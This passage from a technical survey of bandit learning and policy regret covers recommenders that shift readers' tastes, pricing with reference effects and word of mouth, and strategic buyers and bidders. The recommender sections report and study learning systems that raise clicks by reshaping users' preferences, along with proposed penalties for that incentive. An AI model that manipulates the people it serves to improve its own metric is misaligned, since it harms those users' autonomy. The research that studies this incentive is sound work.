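Suppose there are only two topics, and one type of reader has an interest of 0.6 in politics and 0.8 in sport. One visit with politics at the top adds 0.018 to the type's loyalty, which increases its weight in the next draw by 1.8%. Its interests become 0.602 and 0.799. After a hundred such visits, they are about 0.76 and 0.65, and the type's weight in the draw has grown nearly eightfold. At these settings, the mix of readers changes much faster than their tastes. In the full simulation, a single type of reader usually takes over within a few hundred visits.

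The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article the visitor will click on. Training rewards it only for the current prediction, not for making readers easier to predict later. Krueger and colleagues compared this setup with population-based training, in which twenty such networks each serve their own copy of the readership. Every ten visits, copies of the most accurate fifth replace the least accurate fifth.

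Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also changed the readership and its interests faster, and changed the interests more overall. Selected networks had shifted their readers more than unselected ones with the same accuracy, but only above 60% accuracy. The update rules guarantee some shift with any recommender, but selection favours networks whose readers have become predictable. A company does something similar by hand if it tries several ranking algorithms on separate groups of readers for months and keeps the one with the most clicks.

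Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the networks from one readership to another, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in two toy problems but not on the news site, where the readerships had diverged.

In one toy problem, which is close to an ordinary bandit, one action lowers today's reward by 1/2 and raises tomorrow's by 1, and the other does neither. The first action is like a story that gets few clicks but leaves readers easier to please. An algorithm that counts only today's reward should avoid it, and never taking it has zero standard regret. But an algorithm that usually repeats its last choice mostly observes what each action earns when repeated, which is 0 for the first and −1/2 for the second. From a favourable start, a simple learner of this kind settled on the first action in 10 of 30 runs. That choice has zero policy regret, so an algorithm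 without foresight can still end up giving up clicks now to make readers easier to please later.

### A menu of stories and a reader with a long memory

Most sites show several stories at once and let the reader choose. In the model of Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, the site picks a menu of k stories out of n in each round, and the reader picks one. Story i has a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and the reader chooses it with probability sᵢ divided by the sum of the scores on the menu. The scores depend on a memory vector v, which lists each story type's share of everything the reader has chosen so far. After t choices, a new choice of story i changes it to

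v′ = (t × v + eᵢ)/(t + 1)

where eᵢ has a 1 for story i and 0 elsewhere. If politics made up 3 of the first 9 choices, choosing it again raises its share from 33% to 40%. After 999 choices, one more moves the share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

With k = 1, the reader has no choice, so this is the ordinary bandit problem. With k = 2, the natural benchmark is the best fixed menu, or the best fixed distribution over menus, evaluated under the tastes it would have produced. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can have sublinear regret against this benchmark, even if it is given the exact function that maps v to the scores.

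A simplified version of the proof has three stories with these scores:

- Science has a score of 0.05 + 0.9 × its own share of past choices.
- Crime has a score of 0.05 + 0.9 × its own share.
- Politics has a score of 0.05 + 0.9 × (1 − the share of crime).

For the first 1,000 rounds, a click on politics or crime earns 0.1 and a click on science earns nothing. In the last 500 rounds, either no story earns anything or every click on science earns 1. The site doesn't know which. Two fixed menus have these average earnings:

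| Menu throughout | Science never pays | Science pays at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and crime | 100 | 100 |
| Crime and science | 50 | 300 |

If the site starts with politics and crime, by round 1,000 the reader has chosen crime about half the time and has never chosen science. The scores are then about 0.5 for crime and 0.05 for science, so the reader picks science from a menu of the two only 9% of the time. Each click on science raises its score only slightly because the memory already holds 1,000 choices. Even if the site always pairs science with the weaker of the other two stories, it gets only about 60 science clicks in the last 500 rounds. The site earns 160 instead of 300.

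If the site starts with crime and science, it loses 50 whenever science never brings a reward. Dividing the first 1,000 rounds between the menus only spreads the regret over the two futures. Making both periods ten times as long makes every loss ten times as large, so the regret grows linearly. Knowing how the reader's tastes develop doesn't help, because the site would have to know in round 1 which taste will bring rewards in round 1,001. Any history can be undone, but this takes about as long as the history itself, so the model fails Ryabko and Hutter's condition that recovery must be fast.

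A second construction in the paper rules out another benchmark, the best mix of stories that a site can get from a reader whose past choices are evenly spread. Getting that mix changes what the reader wants, so the reader may stop choosing it.

### The weaker benchmark

Agarwal and Brown therefore compare their algorithm only with mixes of stories that are available after every possible history. A mix gives each story's share xᵢ of the reader's choices. In a follow-up, Agarwal and Brown (2023), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, give a simple test of whether a mix is available at the current scores. Story i has to be on the menu in a fraction

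μᵢ = k(xᵢ/sᵢ) / Σⱼ(xⱼ/sⱼ)

of rounds, and the mix is possible exactly when no μᵢ exceeds 1. In round 1,001 of the example, a mix of 40% politics, 40% crime and 20% science would require science to be on 143% of the menus.

A mix that is always available earns the same whatever the reader has chosen before, so standard regret and policy regret are equal for this benchmark. The 2022 algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. It first shows the least-chosen stories until the reader's history is evenly spread across the stories, then shifts the history slightly to several nearby points and measures the scores at each. It uses these measurements to estimate the scores for every other history, which works only if the scores follow a fairly simple formula, such as a low-degree polynomial. It then searches for the best mix, discarding mixes that turn out to be unavailable. Learning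 the scores to within ε takes about 1/ε³ rounds, and the remaining error adds about εT to the regret. Setting ε to T^(−1/4) makes both quantities T^(3/4).

This benchmark excludes histories that change a reader so much that the site can't easily bring them back, called "rabbit holes" in the paper. It may also exclude nearly all mixes of stories. In the three-story example, no mix is available after every history. The theorem requires every score to be at least k²/n, which is 0.05 for menus of 5 out of 500 stories. At that minimum, the proof only guarantees that mixes are available when each story's share is within about 1% of an even share, and a wider range requires readers whose tastes change less.

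The horizon is also a problem, because the model describes a single reader. Someone who reads ten stories a day makes 3,650 choices a year, which makes T^(3/4) about 470, not counting constants that grow with the number of stories. Pooling readers would supply more data, but each reader has a different history.

Forgetting helps here, as it did with batches. In the 2023 version, older choices count for less and less. Sublinear regret is possible against nearly every mix if the reader's effective memory grows more slowly than T and a story's score stays roughly proportional to its share of that memory.

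### Readers who steer the algorithm

In all these models, readers click on what they like at the moment. Many real users also consider how a click will change their feed. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives the example of someone who skips a "guilty pleasure" song for fear of getting too many like it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 users. A majority had acted strategically to shape their own recommendations, and 32 had clicked or avoided clicking to influence other people's. Some wanted to help small creators, while others wanted to stop the spread of content they considered harmful. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes similar behaviour on TikTok.

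Users click partly to influence what the algorithm shows them later. Someone who avoids a guilty-pleasure song on a site that learns from clicks might play it on one that doesn't. So the loss functions fₜ may change when the operator installs a different algorithm, even if it shows the same items, and logs from the old algorithm would then be a poor guide to how users respond to the new one.

Readers can also cut their clicks to protect their own views. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, describe an opinion as a number x between −1 and 1, with a starting value x₀. If the reader clicks on an item with position u, the opinion becomes

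x′ = αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

and otherwise it becomes (αx₀ + βx)/(α + β), which is closer to x₀. (The full model adds the influence of friends.)

Suppose α and β are both 0.4, x₀ is 0 and the site always recommends u = 1. If a reader clicks every time, their opinion moves to 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312, and settles at 1/3. Each time the reader doesn't click, their opinion moves halfway back to 0. A reactive reader might tolerate a drift of up to 0.25 and halve their probability of clicking whenever their opinion reaches that limit. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that such a reader's click probability falls to zero in the long run if constant clicking would take their opinion beyond the limit.

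In this example, readers benefit from giving up on the recommendations if they put more than three quarters of the weight on keeping their opinion and the rest on the benefit of reading. The site eventually earns nothing from them. In a bandit algorithm's data, they would look like readers who had grown bored with the topic, but resting the topic for a few weeks wouldn't bring them back.

### Should an algorithm get credit for changing its readers?

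In the layout example, policy regret was the better measure because it accounted for the fact that users would come to like layout B. Now let A and B be two kinds of news story with the same losses as the layouts. A site that always shows A and leaves its readers' tastes unchanged has a large policy regret, because its readers would have come to prefer B. Standard regret includes neither a reward nor a penalty for changing readers' tastes.

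Some researchers see the ability to change an audience as an advantage. Shah and colleagues describe shifting the population towards the most profitable type of user as an opportunity, and *Influencing Bandits* (2024) studies how a platform should choose its actions to shape preferences. The most profitable change may not be one that readers would choose. *Learning Recommendations While Influencing Interests* (Meshram, Manjunath and Karamchandani, 2018) gives an example in which a user wants one topic 90% of the time. One website covers that topic in 70% of its appearances and another in 25%. If the second pays the recommender 400 per visit and the first only 150, the recommender earns the most by recommending the second 96% of the time.

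In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) regard this as a fault in the objective. Ordinary engagement measures don't account for changes in taste, so a system that completely replaced its users' preferences would score well as long as they kept clicking. They propose an objective that adds up three scores for the items a user picks, based on the user's current tastes, the tastes the user started with, and the tastes the user would have developed with randomly chosen items.

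They tested this on simulated users whose choices are easier to predict in some regions of taste than in others:

| Items judged by | Short-horizon system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its users would earlier have found the items it showed them worthless. The penalty reduced engagement by 30% and greatly improved the other two scores, as expected, because the training included them. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

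An operator who accepts this view would use past logs to forecast how each candidate ranking would change readers' tastes before launching it. After the launch, the operator would compare readers' tastes with those of a small group shown randomly selected stories. Both steps depend on an assumed link between tastes and clicks, because tastes can't be observed directly. In the simulation, forecasts from a learned model were too favorable to the long-horizon system without the penalty but still ranked it below the one with the penalty.

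One objection is that every front page changes its readers, even a random one. If 60% of a newsroom's stories are about football, a random page will teach people to follow football. A newspaper that gets its readers interested in foreign news has also changed their tastes, probably on purpose. Carroll and colleagues ask what "naturally" could mean here, and call the random page an approximation. Krueger and colleagues add that people rightly change their minds because of good arguments or evidence. They would rather remove the algorithm's incentive to change readers than reward it for keeping them as they are. A short horizon partly removes that incentive, but the short-horizon system in the simulation still pushed its users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less strongly.

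People who reject any neutral baseline would have the operator compare the candidate rankings with one another, by looking at how the readers of each differ after six months in what they read and believe. Editors can then judge the direction of the change, and readers can say whether they welcome it. This comparison gives an algorithm nothing to optimise automatically, which supporters of this approach may see as a merit. But rejecting a neutral baseline doesn't show that the penalty for changing readers' tastes should be zero, which is the value a site chooses when it has no penalty.

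A third view is that the trouble comes from counting clicks too soon. If a ranking makes people worse off, they will eventually say so or leave, so the operator should measure satisfaction and return visits months later. Facebook's two-year test of its clickbait filters supports this view, since the early result later reversed. The departing-bandit model applies the same idea by counting all of a reader's clicks until they leave.

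But this works only if readers come to regret the change. Readers whose tastes have shifted so that they now enjoy the page will report satisfaction, and a system that optimises long-term satisfaction is rewarded for shifting them. A survey of current readers also misses those who left. Defenders could reply that the later self is the proper judge. That is reasonable for someone who has learned to like opera, but harder to defend for political views that shifted because a feed was designed to keep people engaged. The experiment on X found a shift of that kind.

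Operators can use Google's method of fresh one-day groups to estimate how much of a ranking's success comes from changed readers. Suppose the old page has a click rate of 8%, readers who have had the new ranking for six months click at 12%, and a random group that normally gets the old page clicks at 9% when shown the new ranking for a day. The better choice of stories then accounts for one of the four extra percentage points, and the other three come from readers who changed or left. Policy regret counts all four as success.

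## Pricing when discounts change demand and buyers plan ahead

A discount can earn less than the full price on every day it runs and still pay for itself later. Suppose a shop buys a product for 5 and sells it at either 10 or 6. At 10 it sells 10 a day and earns 50. At 6 it sells 30 a day and earns 30. But some bargain buyers come to like the product, so every 100 discounted sales permanently raise demand at full price by one sale a day.

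If the shop offers the discount for 30 days, it makes 900 discounted sales and gains nine lasting sales a day. It earns 900 in those 30 days and 95 a day for the other 335, or 32,725 in total. Charging 10 all year earns 18,250.

A bandit algorithm that compares daily profits drops the discount, because the discount earns 30 a day and the full price earns 50. Testing prices in batches makes the comparison even more misleading. After a batch at 6, the next batch at 10 earns more than 50 a day, and the algorithm attributes the extra profit to the full price, although it comes from customers the discount brought in.

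Policy regret doesn't reveal the problem either. Charging 6 all year earns 10,950, so the best fixed price is 10, and a shop that never offers a discount has zero policy regret. The 30-day plan earns 14,475 more than that shop. Under standard regret, the plan even looks like a mistake, because charging full price on any of the 30 days would have earned more that day. These differences add up to about 1,250.

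The operator can correct this by crediting each discounted sale with the profit it brings later. A first day at a price of 6 earns 30 that day and another 546 over the rest of the year, so it is worth 576 in total. *Batched Bandits with Crowd Externalities* studies a similar choice between running a service with advertisements, which brings in money but annoys users, and running it without them, which costs money but pleases users. It assumes that the operator can observe how much each option makes the crowd grow. A shop would have to measure this effect, and it shouldn't expect gains this large, since the after-effects of Alibaba's discounts were well under 1%.

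With the credit included, the best plan is to offer the discount for 176 days, which earns 64,626. By then the shop would have gained more than 50 lasting sales a day, five times its original demand, and few markets have room for that much growth. The example also assumes that customers who have paid 6 for half a year will then pay 10. To plan a discount properly, the shop needs a model of how demand develops.

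### Discounts that lower the price people expect

Many customers judge a price against what they think the product normally costs, which economists call the reference price. Agrawal and Tang (2024), in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects*, write average demand at price p and reference price r as

D(p, r) = H(p) + η⁺ × max(r − p, 0) − η⁻ × max(p − r, 0)

H(p) is the demand without the reference effect. Each unit of price below r adds η⁺ sales, and each unit above r removes η⁻. Customers are loss-averse if η⁻ is larger than η⁺, which means a price rise drives away more of them than an equal cut attracts.

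The reference price depends on past prices, so the customers are an adaptive adversary. How long their memory lasts depends on how they form it. The usual model gives recent prices more weight:

rₜ₊₁ = ζrₜ + (1 − ζ)pₜ

With ζ = 0.9, a past price loses 10% of its influence every day. Agrawal and Tang instead use a plain average, in which a price from last year counts as much as yesterday's:

rₜ₊₁ = (r₁ + p₁ + … + pₜ)/(t + 1)

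They argue that customers no longer have to rely on memory to judge a price. Google labels some hotel rates as "28% less than usual", and several websites track the price history of Amazon products.

Suppose the shop launches its product today and customers expect to pay 10. Leave out the lasting customers, let η⁺ and η⁻ both be 2, and let the shop also charge 8, at which it would sell 20 a day. Profits over the first year are then:

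| Price plan | Recent prices count more (ζ = 0.9) | All past prices count equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 all year | 18,250 | 18,250 |
| 6 for 30 days, then 10 | 17,344 | 14,702 |
| 8 all year | 22,020 | 21,978 |
| 10 for 60 days, then 8 | 21,420 | 22,617 |

The 30-day discount now loses money in both columns. With ζ = 0.9, it attracts about 77 extra sales because a price of 6 looks cheap, and later loses the same number because a price of 10 looks expensive. Each extra sale earns 1, while each lost sale would have earned 5.

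The last two rows show why it matters how long buyers remember past prices. Starting at 10 makes a later price of 8 look like a bargain. If recent prices count more, this impression fades within weeks and doesn't make up for 60 days at the wrong price. If all prices count equally, it lasts all year, and the markdown beats every fixed price.

Suppose customers judge a price against an average of past prices that gives recent ones more weight. If demand is linear and customers are at least as sensitive to losses as to gains, earlier work found that the best fixed price earns within a constant of the best possible plan, however long the horizon T, so policy regret against fixed prices is a sensible measure. When the average weights all past prices equally, Agrawal and Tang prove that every fixed price can fall short of the best plan by an amount proportional to T. They also prove that some plan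 that never raises the price is always optimal or earns within about ln T of the optimum.

Loss-averse customers and customers who respond more to gains call for different pricing algorithms. For loss-averse customers, the algorithm in den Boer and Keskin's *Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning and Reference Effects* (2022) changes the price very slowly, which keeps the reference price under control while sales data accumulate. According to Agrawal and Tang, its regret is of order √T/(1 − ζ)², ignoring logarithms and the price range, when recent prices count more. Lengthening the memory from ζ = 0.9 to ζ = 0.99 therefore multiplies the bound by 100. Den Boer and Keskin also provide a statistical test of which type of customer a seller has. If customers remember only the last price and ignore losses, the best plan is a repeating cycle of markdowns.

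For the plain average, Agrawal and Tang use the fact that two numbers determine the whole markdown. When the reference price is high, the best price for a single day is C₁r + C₂, and the same C₁ and C₂ fix the best sequence. (In the shop example, this price is 8.21 when customers expect 10 and 8.07 when they expect 9.) The algorithm works as follows:

1. Bring the reference price to a chosen level by charging more or less for a few rounds.
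2. Charge slightly above or below the current guess of the best single-day price, and use the revenue to improve the guess.
3. Repeat these two steps about √T times, then do the same at a second reference level.
4. Draw the line through the two best prices to get C₁ and C₂, then follow the markdown they imply.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret against the best sequence of prices is of order √T, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate. The algorithm has to test prices early, while a few days of new prices can still change the average past price substantially. After 300 days, raising that average from 8 to 9 would take another 300 days at a price of 10.

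*Learning to Price with Reference Effects* (2017) allows demand to depend on the price history in any way, which makes its regret bound more abstract. Its method, Thompson Pricing, is a heuristic that treats pricing as a reinforcement learning problem.

### Evidence from vending machines

Xu (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, tested the effect on 818 fresh-food vending machines in places such as offices and hospitals. Some machines kept their old prices for three to six months, while others charged 3% or 6% more. Then, for eight weeks, some machines in each group charged the same discounted price for two hours on Mondays and Tuesdays. As in Google's advertising tests, any difference in sales during those hours had to come from what customers had seen before.

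Customers who were used to higher prices bought more. A 10% higher past price raised revenue by about 1% over the whole period and almost 3% in the first four weeks, although the largest price difference tested was 6%. In the last four weeks, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The screen showed the earlier price crossed out beside the discount, so some customers may have reacted to the display rather than to their memory of past prices. Xu replies that the crossed-out price stayed the same while the effect faded. That is reasonable evidence that memory played a role, though people may also stop noticing a crossed-out price after a few weeks. The fading fits the model based on recent prices better than the one based on a plain average, since a few hours of discounts a week would hardly change an average built up over months. Hotels whose websites display a yearly average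 may be different.

In Xu's simulations, based on the fitted model, a firm that accounts for reference prices earns 28% more than one that keeps the fixed prices from an A/B test. Three quarters of this gain comes from estimating price sensitivity correctly and the rest from timing the discounts. A firm that optimises its prices using the ordinary A/B result earns 30% less than one that leaves them unchanged, because it mistakes a temporary reaction to a price change for customers' lasting sensitivity to price.

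### Word of mouth and new products

The opening example let lasting customers accumulate without limit. The Bass model, which marketing researchers have used since 1969 to forecast sales of new products, has a market of m people who each buy once. Agrawal, Yin and Zeevi (2021), in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning under the Bass Model*, use a version with prices, in which the rate of sales is

m × e^(−p) × (α + βX) × (1 − X)

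X is the share of the market that has already bought. People buy on their own at a rate set by α and because of other buyers at a rate set by β. The factor 1 − X reduces sales as fewer potential buyers remain. Raising the price by 1 divides sales by e, or about 2.7.

If the seller knows α and β, the best price when a share x has bought is

p*(x) = 1 + ln[(α + βx)(1 − x) / ((α + βX_T)(1 − X_T))]

where X_T is the share that will have bought by the end. Take α = 0.1, β = 1 and a selling period of 10 months. The best plan starts at a price of 0.27, raises it to 1.38 by the time 45% of the market has bought, and lowers it to 1 at the end, when 76% have. The low opening price recruits people who will recommend the product. If β is smaller than α, word of mouth is too weak to justify this, and the price should fall from the start.

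A seller who doesn't know α and β struggles to learn β early on, because the effect of recommendations is hard to see when few people have bought. The algorithm of Agrawal and colleagues charges the first m^(2/3) buyers a very low price and estimates α from how quickly they arrive. It then works in stages, each with twice as many buyers as the last. Each stage starts by charging another m^(2/3) buyers the low price to improve the estimate of β. The algorithm then charges the remaining buyers slightly less than the estimated best price, because losing a customer usually costs more than undercharging one.

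Regret grows as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, where m is the size of the market. Agrawal and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for algorithms that change the price only after a sale and keep the price below a certain limit. The size of the market matters more than the length of the selling period because a seller can't return to the time when only 5% of people owned the product. With a million potential buyers, the algorithm may charge the low price to about 80,000 of them.

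In the example above, the proof's condition for estimating α with 95% confidence holds only if there are more than 70 trillion potential buyers. The algorithm may well work in smaller markets, but Agrawal and colleagues didn't test it on data.

Word of mouth can also change which buyers come. In the model of Shah and colleagues, which the news section applied to topics, satisfied buyers attract others like them. A shop might promote either a budget or a premium version of a product, each of which appeals to a different kind of buyer. Let s be the strength with which satisfied buyers attract similar ones (the exponent α in the news section). If s is above 1, a shop that promotes the versions at random for a while and then commits to one has regret proportional to T. This is because early luck can let one group crowd out the other before the shop knows which is worth more.

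A trial that always promotes the version with the fewest sales avoids this. The regret is about T^(1−s) (ln T)^s for s < 1, (ln T)² for s = 1, and (ln T)^s for s > 1. A weak attraction is harder to deal with than a strong one, because buyers drawn in by the worse version keep coming for longer. Over a million visits, ignoring constants, the regret is about 3,700 for s = 1/2 and 190 for s = 1.

### Starting low or starting high

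Word of mouth favours a low price at first and a higher one later, while a long-lasting reference price favours the opposite. The Bass model includes only the first effect and Agrawal and Tang's model only the second, so an operator who picks one of them is also choosing whether the price should rise or fall over time.

In the shop example, a 30-day discount gives up 600 in profit during the month, and reference prices add to this loss. Each lasting extra sale a day earns 1,675 over the rest of the year. If recent prices count more toward the reference price, the discount pays off when at least one in about 1,660 discounted sales creates a lasting daily sale. If all past prices count equally, the threshold is one in 425. The opening example assumed one in 100, so the discount would be worthwhile in both cases.

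An operator can measure both effects by charging random groups different prices for a month or two and then charging everyone the same. The number of buyers in each group shows how many customers the discount won or lost. The difference in purchases between established customers who had the discount and similar customers who never did shows how the discount changed the first group's reference price.

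### Buyers who refuse good offers

The customers discussed so far react out of habit, but a large buyer that deals with the same seller thousands of times can also plan. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies advertisers who buy space on web pages through automated auctions. Often only one advertiser wants a particular space, so the reserve price is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

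Suppose each ad space is worth 0.9 to the advertiser, and the seller's bandit algorithm offers it at either 0.8 or 0.2. If the advertiser accepts every price below 0.9, it will soon pay 0.8 nearly every time and gain 0.1 per space. If it refuses 0.8, the algorithm learns that 0.8 never sells and mostly offers 0.2. If the algorithm then offers 0.8 in only 100 of 1,000 rounds, the advertiser gains 630 instead of about 100, and the seller earns 180 instead of about 800.

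The seller's standard regret is only 20 because, given those refusals, the best price was 0.2, which would have earned 200. An algorithm with lower regret would settle on 0.2 even sooner. Policy regret is also 20, because the advertiser's rule, "refuse anything above 0.2", doesn't depend on past prices, which makes the advertiser an oblivious adversary.

But the advertiser follows this rule only because the algorithm can learn. If the seller had permanently committed to a price of 0.8, refusing would have gained the advertiser nothing. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from a buyer who accepts every offer worth taking. They assume the buyer knows the seller's algorithm and responds to it optimally. In the example, strategic regret is 620.

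Whether the seller can learn depends on the buyer's patience. Suppose the buyer values a gain in round t at γ^(t−1) times the same gain in round 1. The sum of these weights, T_γ, is roughly the number of rounds the buyer cares about. Amin and colleagues prove that for any selling algorithm, some buyer causes strategic regret of at least T_γ/12. If the buyer is as patient as the seller, T_γ equals T and the regret is linear in T. The seller can still gather information, but any attempt to use it gives the buyer a reason to mislead.

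If T_γ is much smaller than T, the seller can learn. For a buyer whose value v never changes, Amin and colleagues propose an algorithm called Monotone, which starts at a price of 1, multiplies it by a number β slightly below 1 after each refusal, and never raises it. Refusing once more lowers all future prices a little but delays the first purchase. A buyer gives in when the price reaches about

v/(1 + (1 − β)T_γ)

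With β set to √T/(1 + √T), regret is at most of order T_γ√T. Over a million rounds with γ = 0.99, the seller earns about 91% of the buyer's value.

A real advertiser may be far more patient than γ = 0.99 implies. If an advertiser is offered 10,000 spaces a day and values a purchase half as much for each day it is delayed, T_γ is about 14,400. Over a year, under Monotone with the same rule for β, this advertiser could hold out until the price fell to 12% of its value for the space. A seller who knew the advertiser's patience could lower the price much more slowly, by about four millionths per refusal. If the space is worth 0.5 to the advertiser, the seller would then lose about 10% of the possible revenue, with half of that loss coming in the first weeks, when nothing sells.

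When the buyer's value varies from round to round, Amin and colleagues use an algorithm called Phased, which offers every price a set number of times and then charges the best one for the rest of the phase. Each phase is twice as long as the one before. The buyer can influence later prices only during the trial rounds. Longer trials discourage lying, because the buyer has to refuse more good offers before it benefits.

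*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) later proved that no algorithm of Monotone's general type can have strategic regret below order √T. Its own algorithm, which discourages buyers from refusing prices below their value, comes within a factor of about ln T of the lower bound. Recent work such as *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) still assumes a patient seller and an impatient buyer. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) handles several bidders by updating prices rarely and sometimes drawing them at random. A false bid then risks an immediate loss and barely affects later prices, so bidders bid close to their true values.

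Refusals to buy are less of a risk for an ordinary shop. One shopper among 100,000 can't noticeably lower the price by not buying, so no one gains by pretending not to want the product if the algorithm never sets a customer's price from that customer's own history. Shoppers can still wait for a sale they expect. Personal prices are riskier, since a customer who abandons a shopping cart and promptly receives a discount will probably do it again.

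### Bidders whose learning reveals their value

The roles can also be reversed when advertisers bid with learning algorithms, as many do, and the auction platform plans ahead. *Robust Online Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2025) considers a bidder with a fixed, private value. It proves that if the bidder's algorithm keeps standard regret sublinear against every sequence of prices, a platform that knows the algorithm can eventually take almost all of the bidder's profit.

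Low standard regret makes the bidder vulnerable. If the platform holds a price long enough, the algorithm has to settle on the best response, which shows whether the price is above or below the bidder's value. Suppose the value is 0.4. The platform tries a few prices, sees where the bidder stops buying, and charges 0.39 from then on. The bidder gains 0.01 per purchase and has almost no regret, because not buying would have been slightly worse.

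This only appears to conflict with *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) and *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026), which both study low-regret bidding algorithms that a seller can't exploit. They define a bidder as safe if the seller earns no more on average than from the best one-off auction for the known distribution of values. If the value is always 0.4 and the seller knows it, the best one-off auction already charges 0.4. The definition therefore doesn't protect the bidder in Okumura's model, though it does protect bidders whose value changes from round to round.

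Okumura's remedy is the Explore-Exploit-Punish algorithm. It tries each bid, picks the best, and records how often that bid won and the price paid. If later results clearly differ from these records, the algorithm stops buying for good, so the platform gains little by raising the price after the trial. The platform does best to set a reasonable price from the start.

This works if the auction is completely stable or run by a platform that adapts to the bidder, but many real auctions are neither. If other advertisers bid more before Christmas, the price rises without any manipulation, and the algorithm would quit bidding during the advertiser's best season. An advertiser could instead pause for a few weeks, but the theorem doesn't cover temporary pauses.

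### When both sides use learning algorithms

A shop and a large customer may both use ordinary learning algorithms instead of planning ahead. In that case, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that each can have low standard regret and low policy regret at the same time. They also proved that the two measures can conflict in general environments, but that conflict requires an opponent who reacts abruptly.

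Their condition is stability. Change the opponent's last m actions in every round, and add up how much the algorithm's probabilities would shift over all T rounds. The algorithm is stable if this total, S(T), grows more slowly than T. For Exp3 it is at most about m√T, because each round changes the weights only slightly. A player with standard regret R(T) who faces a stable opponent then has policy regret of at most

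R(T) + cS(T)

where c depends on the size of the payoffs. If the opponent hardly reacts to the last m actions, replacing those actions hardly changes what the player would have earned. With a memory of 14 and 10,000 rounds, m√T is 1,400, or 14% of the rounds, before multiplying by c.

The version of policy regret in this theorem replaces only the last m actions, where m must be much smaller than √T, so it leaves out most of what an algorithm learns over thousands of rounds. An advertiser can slowly train a seller's Exp3 algorithm to lower its price even though the algorithm is stable.

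Players with low standard regret approach an equilibrium in which no one would gain by switching if the others carried on as before. For players with low policy regret, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues define a policy equilibrium, in which no one would gain by switching once the others have reacted. A policy equilibrium must therefore specify how each player would respond to different recent actions, as well as what they actually do. Every equilibrium of the first kind is also a policy equilibrium, but not the other way round.

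In a made-up example, two shops each charge a high or a low price every day. Each earns 3 a day if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one shop charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Each shop starts high and then copies the other's price from the day before, so both stay high. Neither has policy regret, since a shop that always charged the low price would earn 4 on the first day and 1 a day after that. Each has a standard regret of 1 a day, because the low price would have earned it 4 instead of 3 if the other shop had stayed high. Two shops with low standard regret would end up charging the low price nearly every day, which would be better for their customers than the high prices charged by the shops with no policy regret.

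### Reactions to a whole pricing policy

A seller often can't see what drives demand, such as a competitor's stock or a buyer's budget. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* covers this case when the opponent responds to the learner's last m policies. Its algorithm keeps every model of the market and the opponent that fits the data reasonably well. It then picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable of these models and uses it for a long stretch, stopping early if the results contradict that model.

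Policy regret is then of order √T plus mH ln T, where H is the number of decisions per episode, and no algorithm can improve on √T. As with planning over recent actions, this is lower than the T^(2/3) of batched Exp3 because the rule for reacting never changes.

For a shop that sets hourly prices, faces a memory of 14 days and runs for a year, the memory term alone is about 2,000, out of a maximum possible loss of 8,760. Over ten years, the term falls to about 3% of the maximum, if customers keep the same habits for that long.

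The theorem also requires the opponent's response to change smoothly with the learner's policy. That is plausible for a large population, where a slightly higher price loses slightly more customers. But a single strategic buyer that accepts a price of 0.20 and refuses 0.21 can change its behaviour completely after a tiny change in the seller's policy.
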